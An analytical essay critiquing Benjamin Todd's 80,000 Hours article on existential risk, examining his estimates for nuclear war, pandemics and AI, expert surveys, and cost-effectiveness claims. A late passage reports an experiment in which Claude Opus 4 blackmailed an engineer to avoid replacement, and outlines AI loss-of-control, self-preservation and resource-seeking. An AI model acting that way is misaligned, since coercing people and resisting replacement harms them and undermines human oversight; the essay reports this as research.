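# Benjamin Todd's argument that humanity faces its most dangerous time

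## The article and its claim that progress brings danger

Benjamin Todd, a British author, founded 80,000 Hours with the philosopher William MacAskill in 2011. The charity advises people on how to do good with their careers and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. It belongs to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. In autumn 2017 Todd published an essay on the charity's website titled "Why despite global progress, humanity is probably facing its most dangerous time ever". He argues that people who want to help others through their work should make preventing human extinction their first choice.

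Todd takes his central term, existential risk, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A bad dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if people lived on under it. Extinction risk is the narrower risk that all humans die. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster from which recovery remains possible, such as a war that killed billions but left survivors able to rebuild. Todd often writes of the end of civilisation, which could fall under any of these headings depending on what came afterwards, and this ambiguity matters in his discussion of nuclear war.

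The text has changed since 2017 and is now online as 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*. The date of the first version is slightly unclear. The listing for the narrated edition of Todd's *The case for reducing existential risks* (2017) gives 28 October 2017 and a last update in June 2022, and the 80,000 Hours archive gives the same two months. But some footnotes cite pages that Todd retrieved on 30 October, so he was still editing after 28 October. Todd's *The case for reducing existential risk* (2017), an Effective Altruism Forum post linking to the essay, is dated 1 October.

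Some of the current page was certainly added after the original version. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and trustee of 80,000 Hours, published his book on existential risk in 2020, so his table of risks cannot have been in the original. On the page, 80,000 Hours also points readers to two podcast interviews with Ord, which it considers at least as good an introduction as the essay and "maybe better". In January 2022 Todd commented under the forum post that he still thought the approach was good, but would now give asteroids and nuclear war less emphasis because he thought those risks small. He added that he normally sent people to Ord's book or the podcast instead. The history of progress and the account of the Cuban Missile Crisis appear to be original, because their footnotes cite pages that Todd retrieved in October 2017.

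### The argument in outline

1. Survival comes first. While civilisation lasts, people can go on working at every other problem, and extinction would end all of that work.
2. Progress has given humanity the means to destroy itself, beginning with nuclear weapons, and new technologies will add to those means.
3. The chance of extinction in the next century is therefore at least a few per cent, nearly all of it from human activity.
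4. Extinction would kill everyone alive and also cut off every later generation, so no other problem is larger.
5. Governments and donors spend very little on preventing it.
6. There is useful work to do, although results are harder to measure than in global health.
7. So people who want to help others in general, counting everyone's interests equally, should use their careers for this if they are in a position to.

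Todd credits several forerunners. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that a nuclear war would imperil all of our descendants as well as the people it killed. Bostrom analysed extinction scenarios in 2002 and later argued that preventing existential risk should be a global priority. Ord had compared natural with human-caused risks in unpublished work, and he told much the same story as Todd while writing his book, *The Precipice* (2020). In *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters* (Wiblin, 2017), he traced history from the first humans through farming, science and industry to the point, about 70 years earlier, when humanity became powerful enough to destroy itself. Ord argued that wisdom had grown much more slowly than power, and this became the book's opening theme.

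### Progress and destructive power

The second step gave the essay its original title. Todd begins with the good news that the Industrial Revolution changed a world in which almost everyone had been poor for most of history. Muehlhauser collected the long-run figures behind Todd's main chart in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*. World income per head stayed between roughly 90 and 200 dollars (at 1990 prices) from ancient times until 1800, then rose to about 6,500 by 2000. Before industrialization, average life expectancy peaked at around 30 years, and by the end of the twentieth century it had risen by about 36 more. Democracy and energy use also increased, and Todd adds that literacy, education and individual freedom did too.

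Another line on the chart shows war-making capacity, and it bends upwards as sharply as the others. Todd uses this as evidence that the same progress that made people rich also made them dangerous.

The line doesn't fully support the conclusion Todd draws from it. He describes it as based on estimates of global military power by the historian Ian Morris, but Morris scored only the leading societies of the West and the East, and only relative to one another. Muehlhauser chose the score as a stand-in for the power of technology to help people live as they wish, reasoning that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly passengers and goods. He treated it as a component of well-being, while Todd uses it as a measure of danger. It can reasonably be both, but a rise in military strength doesn't show how likely a war is or whether humanity would survive one.

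Past disasters don't settle the matter either. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed nearly 10% of the world's population and the Second World War about 3%, and he found no lasting change in long-run trends after either one. An optimist could take that as a sign of resilience, but Muehlhauser is more cautious. No sudden catastrophe since the Industrial Revolution has killed more than 5% of humanity, so we can't tell from history how a modern economy would cope with anything much worse.

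Todd concedes in a footnote that the suffering of animals in factory farms, perhaps well over 30 billion of them a year, could outweigh the gains in human welfare. This would not affect his argument about danger, which requires only that people have become more powerful.

Todd compares each new technology to a bet against a single number in roulette. Humanity usually wins, but each time there is a small chance that it loses everything. This is alarming because the bets are repeated. If every bet carries a chance *p* of disaster, the chance of surviving *n* bets is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. On a European wheel, which has 37 pockets, *p* is about 2.7%, and the chance of surviving 25 bets is about one half. Todd gives no figure for *p*, and one this high would be hard to reconcile with the number of inventions humanity has already survived. The comparison shows that small risks add up, but it isn't evidence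 of how large the risks from new technology are.

Todd considers nuclear weapons the first technology of this destructive kind, and his main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. As he tells it, American leaders had decided to invade Cuba at once, without meeting again, if the enemy shot down one of their spy planes. They lost one the next day, but President Kennedy called a meeting anyway and decided against invading. Some commanders in Cuba had authority to fire tactical nuclear weapons at an invading force, and it later emerged that Fidel Castro favoured nuclear retaliation even if it meant Cuba's annihilation.

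In the best-known episode, American ships dropped dummy depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain, out of radio contact, believed the charges were real and a world war had begun. In Todd's account, he ordered a nuclear strike, but he needed the consent of other senior officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, did not give it.

The historical evidence for a close call is stronger than the evidence for the order. The National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents, identifies the submarine as B-59, under Valentin Savitsky, and confirms that Soviet submarines near the American quarantine line carried nuclear torpedoes. It says that Arkhipov's own account, given at a conference in Moscow in 1997, "implicitly confirms" that the captain could have used a nuclear torpedo, which is a weaker claim than that he ordered its use.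 History News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear Danger* reports that the commander panicked after American tactics had blinded and disoriented him, and that he came close to launching.

Todd also quotes Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war had been "between one in three and even", and presents it as a later judgement on all these events together. According to the newspaper article in his footnote, Kennedy gave those odds during the standoff, and they were for escalation to war, not specifically nuclear war. He probably didn't know then what had happened in B-59's conning tower, so his estimate is unlikely to have accounted for it.

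The example still holds despite this. A handful of frightened people came close to starting a nuclear war, which no handful of people could have done before 1945. But the crisis doesn't show that the war would have been an existential catastrophe. Todd himself reports that modern climate models make a nuclear winter severe enough to kill everyone very unlikely, though he thinks it unclear whether civilisation would recover. The crisis is also odd evidence that *today* is the most dangerous time. The nuclear argument distinguishes the years after 1945 from all earlier ones, but on Kennedy's odds 1962 looks a good deal more dangerous than 2017. To argue that the danger is greatest now, Todd has to rely on newer technologies, above all engineered viruses and advanced AI.

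### Whether growth makes the world safer

80,000 Hours grants that progress also protects people, because wealth and technology make humanity more resilient to natural risks. Astronomers, for example, now track asteroids that earlier generations could not have seen coming. 80,000 Hours also grants that richer countries are, other things equal, better at preventing pandemics. Ebola, for example, took hold in some of the poorest parts of West Africa. Some economists conclude that growth is the best defence, since a richer world will be better able to handle whatever arises.

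Todd replies that some kinds of growth, such as the discovery of new weapons, increase the risks, so it is unclear whether growth in general is a good way to reduce them. He would rather pursue differential technological development, which means developing technologies that protect people before those that threaten them.

That is a fair answer to the objection as he states it. Economists have since produced a stronger version. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, accept that new technology can be dangerous and still conclude that speeding up progress across the board typically lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. They start from a hazard rate δ, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, which depends on the level of technology. The probability of surviving indefinitely is then

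$$S_\infty = e^{-\int_0^\infty \delta_t\,dt}$$

The integral adds up all the risk humanity will ever face. If δ never falls towards zero, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress. If δ eventually falls, because the present is a passing "time of perils", faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. Suppose the world must pass through a stage of technology with a risk of 0.1% a year. Taking a century gives a total risk of about 9.5%, and taking fifty years about 4.9%. Halting progress is the worst choice, because the yearly risk then continues for ever. In a newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

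In roulette, by contrast, ten bets that each have a 1% chance of disaster carry a combined risk of about 9.6%, whether humanity places them over fifty years or a hundred. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a "Russian roulette" model of this sort by the economist Charles Jones, in which accelerating progress doesn't change the total risk, but stopping it can lower the risk. If Todd applied his roulette image literally, he would have a better reply to the economists than the one he wrote.

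The roulette image fits his main example badly. The history of the bomb contains one true roulette bet. Scientists at first worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they judged this unlikely enough to go ahead with a test, and they were right. That danger was over in an instant. The Cuban crisis came seventeen years later, and it arose because large arsenals existed and stood ready for use, as they still do. People run this risk every year, so the economists have a point that if better technology or institutions could end it, sooner would be safer.

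Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that safety is a luxury. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible government gives up more consumption for safety. Risk would then rise and later fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution.

This is less convincing, because it depends on governments choosing well. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum debate on an earlier draft, one participant objected that states, however rich, build dangerous weapons for fear of falling behind their rivals. The nuclear arms race looks like a good example. The philosopher David Thorstad objected, according to a forum *Summary* of his paper, that the draft tied risk to consumption, when technology is the more plausible source of the worst dangers.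 Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their present model escapes this criticism, but they accept that extreme enough policy failures can reverse their result.

The same assumption about wealth can count against growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who must decide whether to accept transformative AI that would raise both consumption and the risk of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the planner tolerates very little risk, however large the boom, because people who are already comfortable have less to gain.

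Whether the benefits of science outweigh its dangers depends heavily on whose forecasts one believes. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, compared the historical benefits of science with the danger that it will help people to engineer deadly viruses. The benefits are clearly greater if he leaves aside the end of civilisation, but the case becomes "considerably murkier" once he includes that possibility. Clancy used forecasts from a tournament in which subject experts debated with superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term questions. He estimates that the experts' figures imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' figures do. On the experts' figures, in one version of his model, anyone who values the long-run future at more than a hundred years of present welfare should not want science to go faster.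 On the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards, one would have to value the future enormously to reach that view.

These arguments concern science or growth as a whole, but Todd preferred to be selective about which technologies to advance. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that this was possible. He wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that they can never be separated for long, and that even military secrecy keeps them apart for only perhaps five years. Clancy replies that five years could matter a lot if AI is about to transform society. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also support Todd here. Their result covers only a balanced acceleration of everything, and they note that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well do more against pandemics than changing the overall speed of research.

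## How the article estimates the risk of extinction

Todd estimates the risk from particular dangers over the next century, and AI accounts for most of the total. He bases some of his figures on the historical record and one on a survey, while his figure for nuclear war is little more than a judgement. He never says how likely disaster is on a single spin of his roulette wheel.

### Natural risks, nuclear war and pandemics

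Todd's asteroid figure comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper on extinction scenarios. Bostrom wrote that a body at least a kilometre wide hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, or 1 in 5,000 per century. This is the chance of an impact, not of extinction. Bostrom thought an asteroid would probably have to be 3 to 10 kilometres wide to kill everyone, and 80,000 Hours notes that some people therefore consider the 1 in 5,000 figure too high.

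Todd took a ceiling of about 1 in 300 per century for all natural risks combined from an unpublished paper by Ord. In a later interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord explained how to set such a ceiling. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk were 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. At 1 in 300 per century it would still be only about 1 in 800, so a much higher natural risk is very hard to reconcile with humanity’s long survival.

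The argument covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered yet, which a list of known hazards can't do. One weakness is that anyone estimating the risk must belong to a species that survived, however poor its chances were. The argument also can't be used for human-caused risks, because humanity has had nuclear weapons for less than a century.

Todd doubts that anyone could confidently put the risk of nuclear war ending civilisation over the next hundred years at 0.3% or less, but he gives no calculation. The figure is almost the same as the ceiling for natural risks (1 in 300, or 0.33%), so it seems to be a threshold he thinks nuclear war exceeds rather than a separate estimate.

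Todd gives no figure for the risk of extinction from climate change or engineered pandemics. He reports estimates of a 10% chance of more than 6 degrees of warming and perhaps a 1% chance of 9 degrees, but he doubts that even 13 degrees would directly kill everyone, so he ranks climate change below nuclear war, which could cause a nuclear winter. On pandemics, he starts from the Spanish flu, which killed over 3% of the world's population in 1918–19, and imagines an engineered virus that is just as contagious, deadlier, and able to spread for years undetected. He suggests that a couple of people with biology PhDs might be able to make one, and *The Guardian* bought segments of smallpox DNA by mail order in 2006. This is a reason to worry about access to the technology, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is or whether anyone would survive it.

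### The estimate for AI

For AI, Todd relied on *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017). In May and June 2016, they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it within 45 years. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that its long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely good" and a 5% chance that it would be "extremely bad", as in human extinction.

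Todd adds that the forecast gave a 75% chance of high-level machine intelligence by the end of the century. He then multiplies:

$$0.75 \times 0.05 = 0.0375 \approx 4\%$$

Multiplying the chance that the technology arrives by the chance of disaster if it does would be the right way to calculate one person's estimate of the risk of an AI disaster, but Todd multiplies two figures that each summarize many people's answers. The 5% is a median. Todd describes the forecast of dates as a median, but Grace and colleagues produced it by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves.

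Even if both figures are medians, their product could be misleading. Suppose three researchers put the chance of arrival at 95%, 75% and 20%, and the chance of disaster after arrival at 1%, 20% and 5%. The medians are 75% and 5%, which multiply to about 4%, Todd's figure. But multiplying each researcher's own two estimates gives overall chances of disaster of about 1%, 15% and 1%, with a median of 1% and a mean of nearly 6%. Todd also applies the 5% to the next century, although it was an estimate for the long run.

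The forecast dates varied greatly with the wording of the question. Some respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every *job*, after first considering several particular jobs. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance only after 122 years, although a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. If Todd had used this version, the chance of arrival within a century would have been a little under 50%, and his AI estimate a little over 2%. The survey team's blog post, which Todd quotes in a footnote, reports that in one format the chance given for twenty years ahead dropped from 10% to 0.01% when people thought about jobs. Todd says in the main text that the answers varied with the question, but he doesn't account for this uncertainty in his 4% estimate.

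*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) later made the multiplication unnecessary by asking about the risk directly. It surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked some of them for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. Todd's 4% is close to the median but well below the mean, which a minority of very worried researchers pulls up.

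These answers are inconsistent with each other. One group gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, with no time limit. Another group gave 10% for the same outcome caused by humanity's inability to control AI, but one cause can't be more likely than all the possible causes together. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, defends using several wordings as a check on how robust the views are, and points out that every version had a median of 5% or 10%. That seems fair. The survey can't establish whether the median is nearer 5% or 10%, but it shows that the typical respondent didn't regard the risk as negligible.

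### The total, and Ord's table

Todd puts the total risk of extinction in the next century at "over 3%" but doesn't show how he adds it up. AI alone contributes about 4%. Nuclear war, at 0.3%, and natural risks, at their upper limit, would together add only about 0.6%. To reach 3% without AI, he would need a substantial figure for engineered pandemics, and he doesn't give one. He falls back on the claim that, with so many possible dangers, it's hard to be confident that the total is under 1%.

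The article now also includes two estimates made after Todd's. MacAskill puts the risk of extinction this century at around 1%. Ord, in *The Precipice*, puts the risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, but that figure covers all existential risks, not only extinction.

| Risk over the next century | Todd's essay | Ord (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| All natural risks | at most about 1 in 300 | 1 in 10,000 |
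| Naturally arising pandemics | no figure | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | over 0.3% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | no figure | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | no figure | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | no figure | 1 in 30 |
| AI | about 4% | 1 in 10 |
| Other human-caused risks | no figure | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | no figure | 1 in 30 |
| Total | over 3% | 1 in 6 |

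If Ord's risks are independent, multiplying the chances of escaping each one gives about an 82% chance of escaping them all. The total risk is then about 18%, close to his rounded 1 in 6. Leaving out AI cuts the total risk to about 9%. More than half of that 9% comes from the rows for "other" and "unforeseen" risks, neither of which refers to one specific danger that a critic could examine.

Ord calculates his 10% for AI the same way as Todd but with different numbers. He told Wiblin and colleagues that there is about a 50% chance of creating something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance of surviving the transition in charge of our future. He is less confident than Todd that the technology will arrive, but the 20% chance he gives of a bad outcome if it does is four times Todd's. He also writes that his estimates allow for the efforts people will probably make to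 reduce the risks, and that they would otherwise have been substantially higher.

Ord's table broadly matches Todd's ordering, with AI well above nuclear war and nuclear war above natural risks. But Ord's figure for nuclear war is a third of Todd's minimum. His best guess for total natural risk is less than a thirtieth of the upper limit Todd took from him, though both figures can be right. Ord also rates climate change as high as nuclear war, while Todd ranks it lower.

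### Are the experts a million times more worried than the public?

Directly under Ord's table, 80,000 Hours says these figures are "about one million times higher than what people normally think", but near the top of the same page it gives the factor as "over 1,000".

The factor of a million comes from Spencer Greenberg, a social science researcher who surveyed people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In his first survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction within 50 years was 1 in 10 million, or about 1 in 5 million per century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 is roughly 800,000 times higher. But Greenberg repeated the survey three times and got higher answers each time. The highest median was 1 in 100 over 50 years, or about 1 in 50 per century. Ord's estimate is only about eight times that, and MacAskill's 1% is half of it.

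Todd sets all this out in a footnote and agrees that such surveys are very unstable. He retreats to the more careful claim that a large minority of people think the risk is tiny. In each of Greenberg's surveys, over 30% of respondents put it below 1 in 10 million. That supports the essay's opening remark that "many people" don't see the danger, but not a claim about what people *normally* think.

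Later research weighs against the larger claim. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (2024), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, higher than Todd's 3%. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. People gave much lower numbers after seeing examples of very unlikely events, so a change of format can produce nearly the whole factor of a million.

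80,000 Hours has since acknowledged part of this in the title of a 2023 article, *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*. It still thinks the public often worries about the wrong things, such as asteroids and climate change, which it considers unlikely to cause extinction.

### Can anyone estimate such a risk?

80,000 Hours concedes that people who think extinction is very unlikely rarely make a career of studying it, so we should expect the researchers' estimates to be high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Before an event at Harvard, the audience put the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers answering a very similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Differences in wording and more than two years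 of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to do so.

The estimates aren't independent. Michael Aird, a researcher who collected published estimates in a database (Aird, 2020), warned that many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers. Some also put little weight on their own numbers. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said of his estimate of the risk from AI: "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

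This objection applies less to Todd's AI estimate than to Ord's table, because the estimate comes from machine-learning researchers in general and not from people who study extinction. Todd argues that we should expect these researchers to lean towards optimism, since they make their living from the technology. Grace and colleagues also didn't mention the subject in their invitation, and they found only small differences between respondents and people who hadn't replied. But people who are experts in building AI aren't necessarily experts in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. It opens with two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

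Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, so the nearest substitute is to look at how well the same people predict other things. This was one attraction of the tournament whose forecasts Clancy used, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). According to Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, participants first made their own forecasts, then debated within their own group, and then joined mixed teams and forecast again. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

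The experts and superforecasters still disagreed at the end. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. Todd's 4% for AI is close to the experts' estimate and about ten times the superforecasters'.

The superforecasters' recent record gives less reason to side with them than the earlier forecasts that earned them their title. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's report on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Its companion piece, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. This is a reason to discount their low estimate of the risk from AI somewhat, though someone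 can be wrong about the speed of AI progress and right that AI won't kill everyone. The institute plans to use questions that resolve by 2030 to check whether the people who forecast best over five to eight years hold different views on the long-term risks.

Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised the economists' draft, thinks the leading estimates are too high. In a series of essays called *Exaggerating the risks*, he argues that some are inflated by orders of magnitude and that the evidence for them is often slim. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* examines Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Ord argued that as biotechnology becomes cheaper, thousands or millions of times more people will be able to use it, and one of them may want to kill everyone. That is a good reason to think the risk is rising, but it's hard to see how it supports an estimate of 1 in 30 rather than,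 say, 1 in 3,000.

Another critic, James Fodor, put the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, more than 16,000 times lower than Ord's figure for existential catastrophe. Fodor added that nobody should take his own estimate very seriously. When careful people's estimates differ this much, the evidence clearly does little to constrain them.

Todd's best reply is in another footnote, where he cites a 2010 paper by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg on why very low estimates are hard to defend. Any argument for a tiny risk may contain a mistake, so the real estimate has two parts:

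$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{sound})\,p_1 + P(\text{flawed})\,p_2$$

Here *p*₁ is the risk if the argument is sound, and *p*₂ is the risk if it's flawed. Suppose someone calculates a risk of 1 in a million but thinks there is a 1% chance that the calculation is seriously mistaken, and that the risk would then be 1%. The overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure. This is a reason to doubt confident claims that a risk is one in many millions. But the result depends almost entirely on *p*₂, which is a guess, so the argument gives little reason to prefer an estimate of 3% to one of 0.1%.

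### How the AI premise stands now

The biggest change since 2017 is in the forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, and by 2022 the date had moved only to 2060. A year later it was 2047. Grace and colleagues again found the puzzling result that researchers expected full automation of jobs much later, by 2116, but that date too had come forward, by 48 years. Some forecasts for specific milestones now look very pessimistic. In 2016, researchers thought AI would need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. By 2025, AI systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

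Todd put these changes at the centre of his case when he restated it in 2026 in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. He reports that the median estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus of the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI) has fallen from 50 years to five since 2020. AGI means AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as people can. Todd accepts that people dispute the definition, but says that all the major forecasts have shortened a lot. 80,000 Hours is slightly more guarded in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, where it calls AGI within the next decade "surprisingly plausible (though far from guaranteed)".

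Shorter timelines raise Todd's original estimate only slightly. If high-level machine intelligence were certain to arrive this century, his 75% chance of arrival would become 100%, and his 4% risk of disaster would become 5%. The other factor, the chance of disaster after arrival, has hardly changed. The median researcher in 2023 still gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, though the mean had fallen from 14% to 9% in a year. The larger change is that the danger might come sooner, which may leave less time to prepare for it.

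Any case for a much higher risk must therefore concern what happens after AGI arrives, and Todd now gives this far more space than he did in 2017. He argues that AI could take over AI research and improve very quickly, and that people might then lose control of it. Developers can't write goals directly into a modern AI system. They can only reward behaviour that looks good to them, which may teach the system to produce behaviour that only appears good. A system trained to pursue long-term goals may also learn to preserve itself and gather resources, because both are useful for almost any goal.

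Todd supports this with an experiment by the AI company Anthropic on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. In an invented scenario, the model read emails saying that it would soon be replaced and others implying that the engineer replacing it was having an affair. Todd reports that it blackmailed the engineer in 90% of cases. This makes loss of control easier to take seriously than it was in 2017, when the argument was almost entirely theoretical. But the experiment is far from enough to estimate a probability of extinction, and Todd acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether self-preservation caused the blackmail.

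## Why the article ranks these risks above other causes

To decide whether people should work on reducing a 3% risk of extinction or on preventing malaria, Todd applies the three tests 80,000 Hours uses to compare all problems: scale (how many individuals a problem affects), neglectedness (how little people are already doing about it) and solvability (how easy it is to make progress). The charity treats these as factors to multiply, so a problem that does poorly on one test can still rank highest overall.

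### Scale

Todd expects about 10 billion people to be alive in the middle of the century. A 3% chance that they all die amounts to 300 million expected deaths, which he thinks is probably more than the diseases of poverty will cause over the next hundred years. The comparison is fairly close, since malaria and diarrhoea, the two diseases in his footnote, kill about 2.3 million people a year on his figures, and would kill 230 million in a century if the rate stopped falling. He adds at least 100 million expected deaths from disasters that would kill a billion people or more without ending civilisation.

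Future generations make the total far larger. Todd quotes Sagan's estimate that extinction would prevent 500 trillion lives. Sagan assumed a constant population, lives of about 100 years, and another 10 million years for humanity, roughly how long a successful species lasts. A 3% chance of losing 500 trillion lives is an expected loss of 15 trillion, or 50,000 times the 300 million deaths. So almost all of the scale in Todd's argument depends on people who don't exist yet, and on humanity lasting a very long time if it survives this century.

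### Neglectedness

Todd compares annual spending on several causes. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, part of 80,000 Hours' current career guide, has newer figures for some of them.

| Cause | Todd's essay (2017) | Current guide |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $1.5 trillion | no figure |
| Luxury goods | $1.3 trillion | no figure |
| US social welfare | $900 billion | $1.7 trillion |
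| Climate change | over $300 billion | $100 billion |
| The global poor | over $250 billion | under $200 billion (aid) |
| Nuclear security | $1–10 billion | no figure |
| Preventing extreme pandemics | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| AI safety | $10 million | $1 billion |

These figures are very rough. The 2017 figure for the global poor is an estimate of their own income, not of spending to help them. Todd multiplied the number of people below the poverty line by a dollar a day. Climate spending appears to fall only because the guide leaves out more than $1 trillion of climate finance, and the $10 billion for pandemics is an upper estimate. But the gap between AI safety and everything else in 2017 was so large that these problems don't affect Todd's point. He also reported that only about 20 people worked full-time on technical AI safety research.

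Todd argues that these risks are neglected because protection from a global disaster is what economists call a public good, which benefits everyone no matter who pays. About 5% of the world's people live in the United States, so Americans would receive only about 5% of the benefit of what their government spent, and every country does better if the others pay. Most of the people who would benefit haven't been born, so they can't vote or pay. This is a good reason not to infer from low spending that the danger is small, but it doesn't show that more spending would help.

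Todd wrote that he might switch to another issue if the resources for reducing these risks grew a hundredfold, which he thought was "a long way off". Resources for AI safety have since grown by roughly that much. A hundred times the 2017 figure of $10 million is $1 billion, which is the guide's upper estimate. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grant-makers in the field, lists grants of about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, roughly 55 and 180 times the 2017 figure. Many of the entries are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, but the list also leaves out spending by companies and governments.

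The workforce has grown more slowly than funding. The guide cites a 2025 count of about 600 technical researchers, 30 times Todd's figure, and another 500 people in non-technical work. Funding may continue to grow faster than the workforce. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) warns of a possible "funding shock" and asks how much new money the field could use well.

Todd's condition covered existential risks as a group, and for the group it is far from met. Nuclear security and pandemic prevention together already received at least $2 billion a year in 2017, so a hundredfold increase would mean at least $200 billion a year. But AI was the largest risk in his total and by far the most neglected. If each doubling of spending buys about the same amount of progress, an extra dollar for AI safety now achieves around a hundredth of what it did in 2017.

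Todd still thinks far too few people work on AI risks, given that companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in making AI more powerful. But he now asks whether stranger problems that fewer people work on might be more pressing. His top three include the use of AI to concentrate power, which he says only tens of people work on directly. The case for AI safety now depends more on the danger being close, and less on neglect, than it did in 2017.

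### Solvability and the cost of saving a life

Todd concedes that existential risks do worse than global health on the third test. Health charities can measure their results and have decades of evidence about what works, while nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. But he lists things to try, including better disease surveillance, smaller nuclear arsenals, research on controlling AI, and foods that people could produce without sunlight. He argues that a small chance of success is worth taking if the benefit is large enough, which is reasonable but requires some idea of how small the chance is.

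Todd's own estimate of the cost of saving a life counts only people alive today. He supposes that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction over the next century by one percentage point. One per cent of 10 billion people is 100 million, so the cost is $1,000 per life. An earlier version of the page used $10 billion, which gave $100 per life. 80,000 Hours explains in a footnote that it replaced the old figures with more conservative, illustrative ones. It cites no new evidence for the tenfold change, so neither estimate should be relied on much. The calculation also defines the present generation loosely, since the world had fewer than 8 billion people in 2017 and most of them will have died of other causes before the century is over.

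Greg Lewis, a biosecurity expert, made a more careful estimate in 2018, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. He began with a population of 7.6 billion, who would lose an average of 32.5 years each if everyone died at once. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly across the years. His model gave an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, or about $300,000 per life. Todd compares this with the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets and at the time saved a life for about $7,500. He concludes that reducing existential risk is better or "in the same ballpark", but on Lewis's figures, saving a life this way costs 40 times as much as with bed nets. Comparing the cost per year of life would widen the gap, because bed nets mainly save young children.

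Todd replies that Lewis is too pessimistic. He thinks the risk is several times higher than 1%, and that the next billion dollars would reduce it by more than Lewis assumes if it went to the most neglected areas, such as AI safety. He wouldn't be surprised if the cost per life saved were below $100, which is 3,000 times lower than Lewis's figure. Tripling the risk might bring the cost down to $100,000. The money would then have to reduce the risk 1,000 times more effectively than Lewis assumes, and Todd gives almost no evidence for that.

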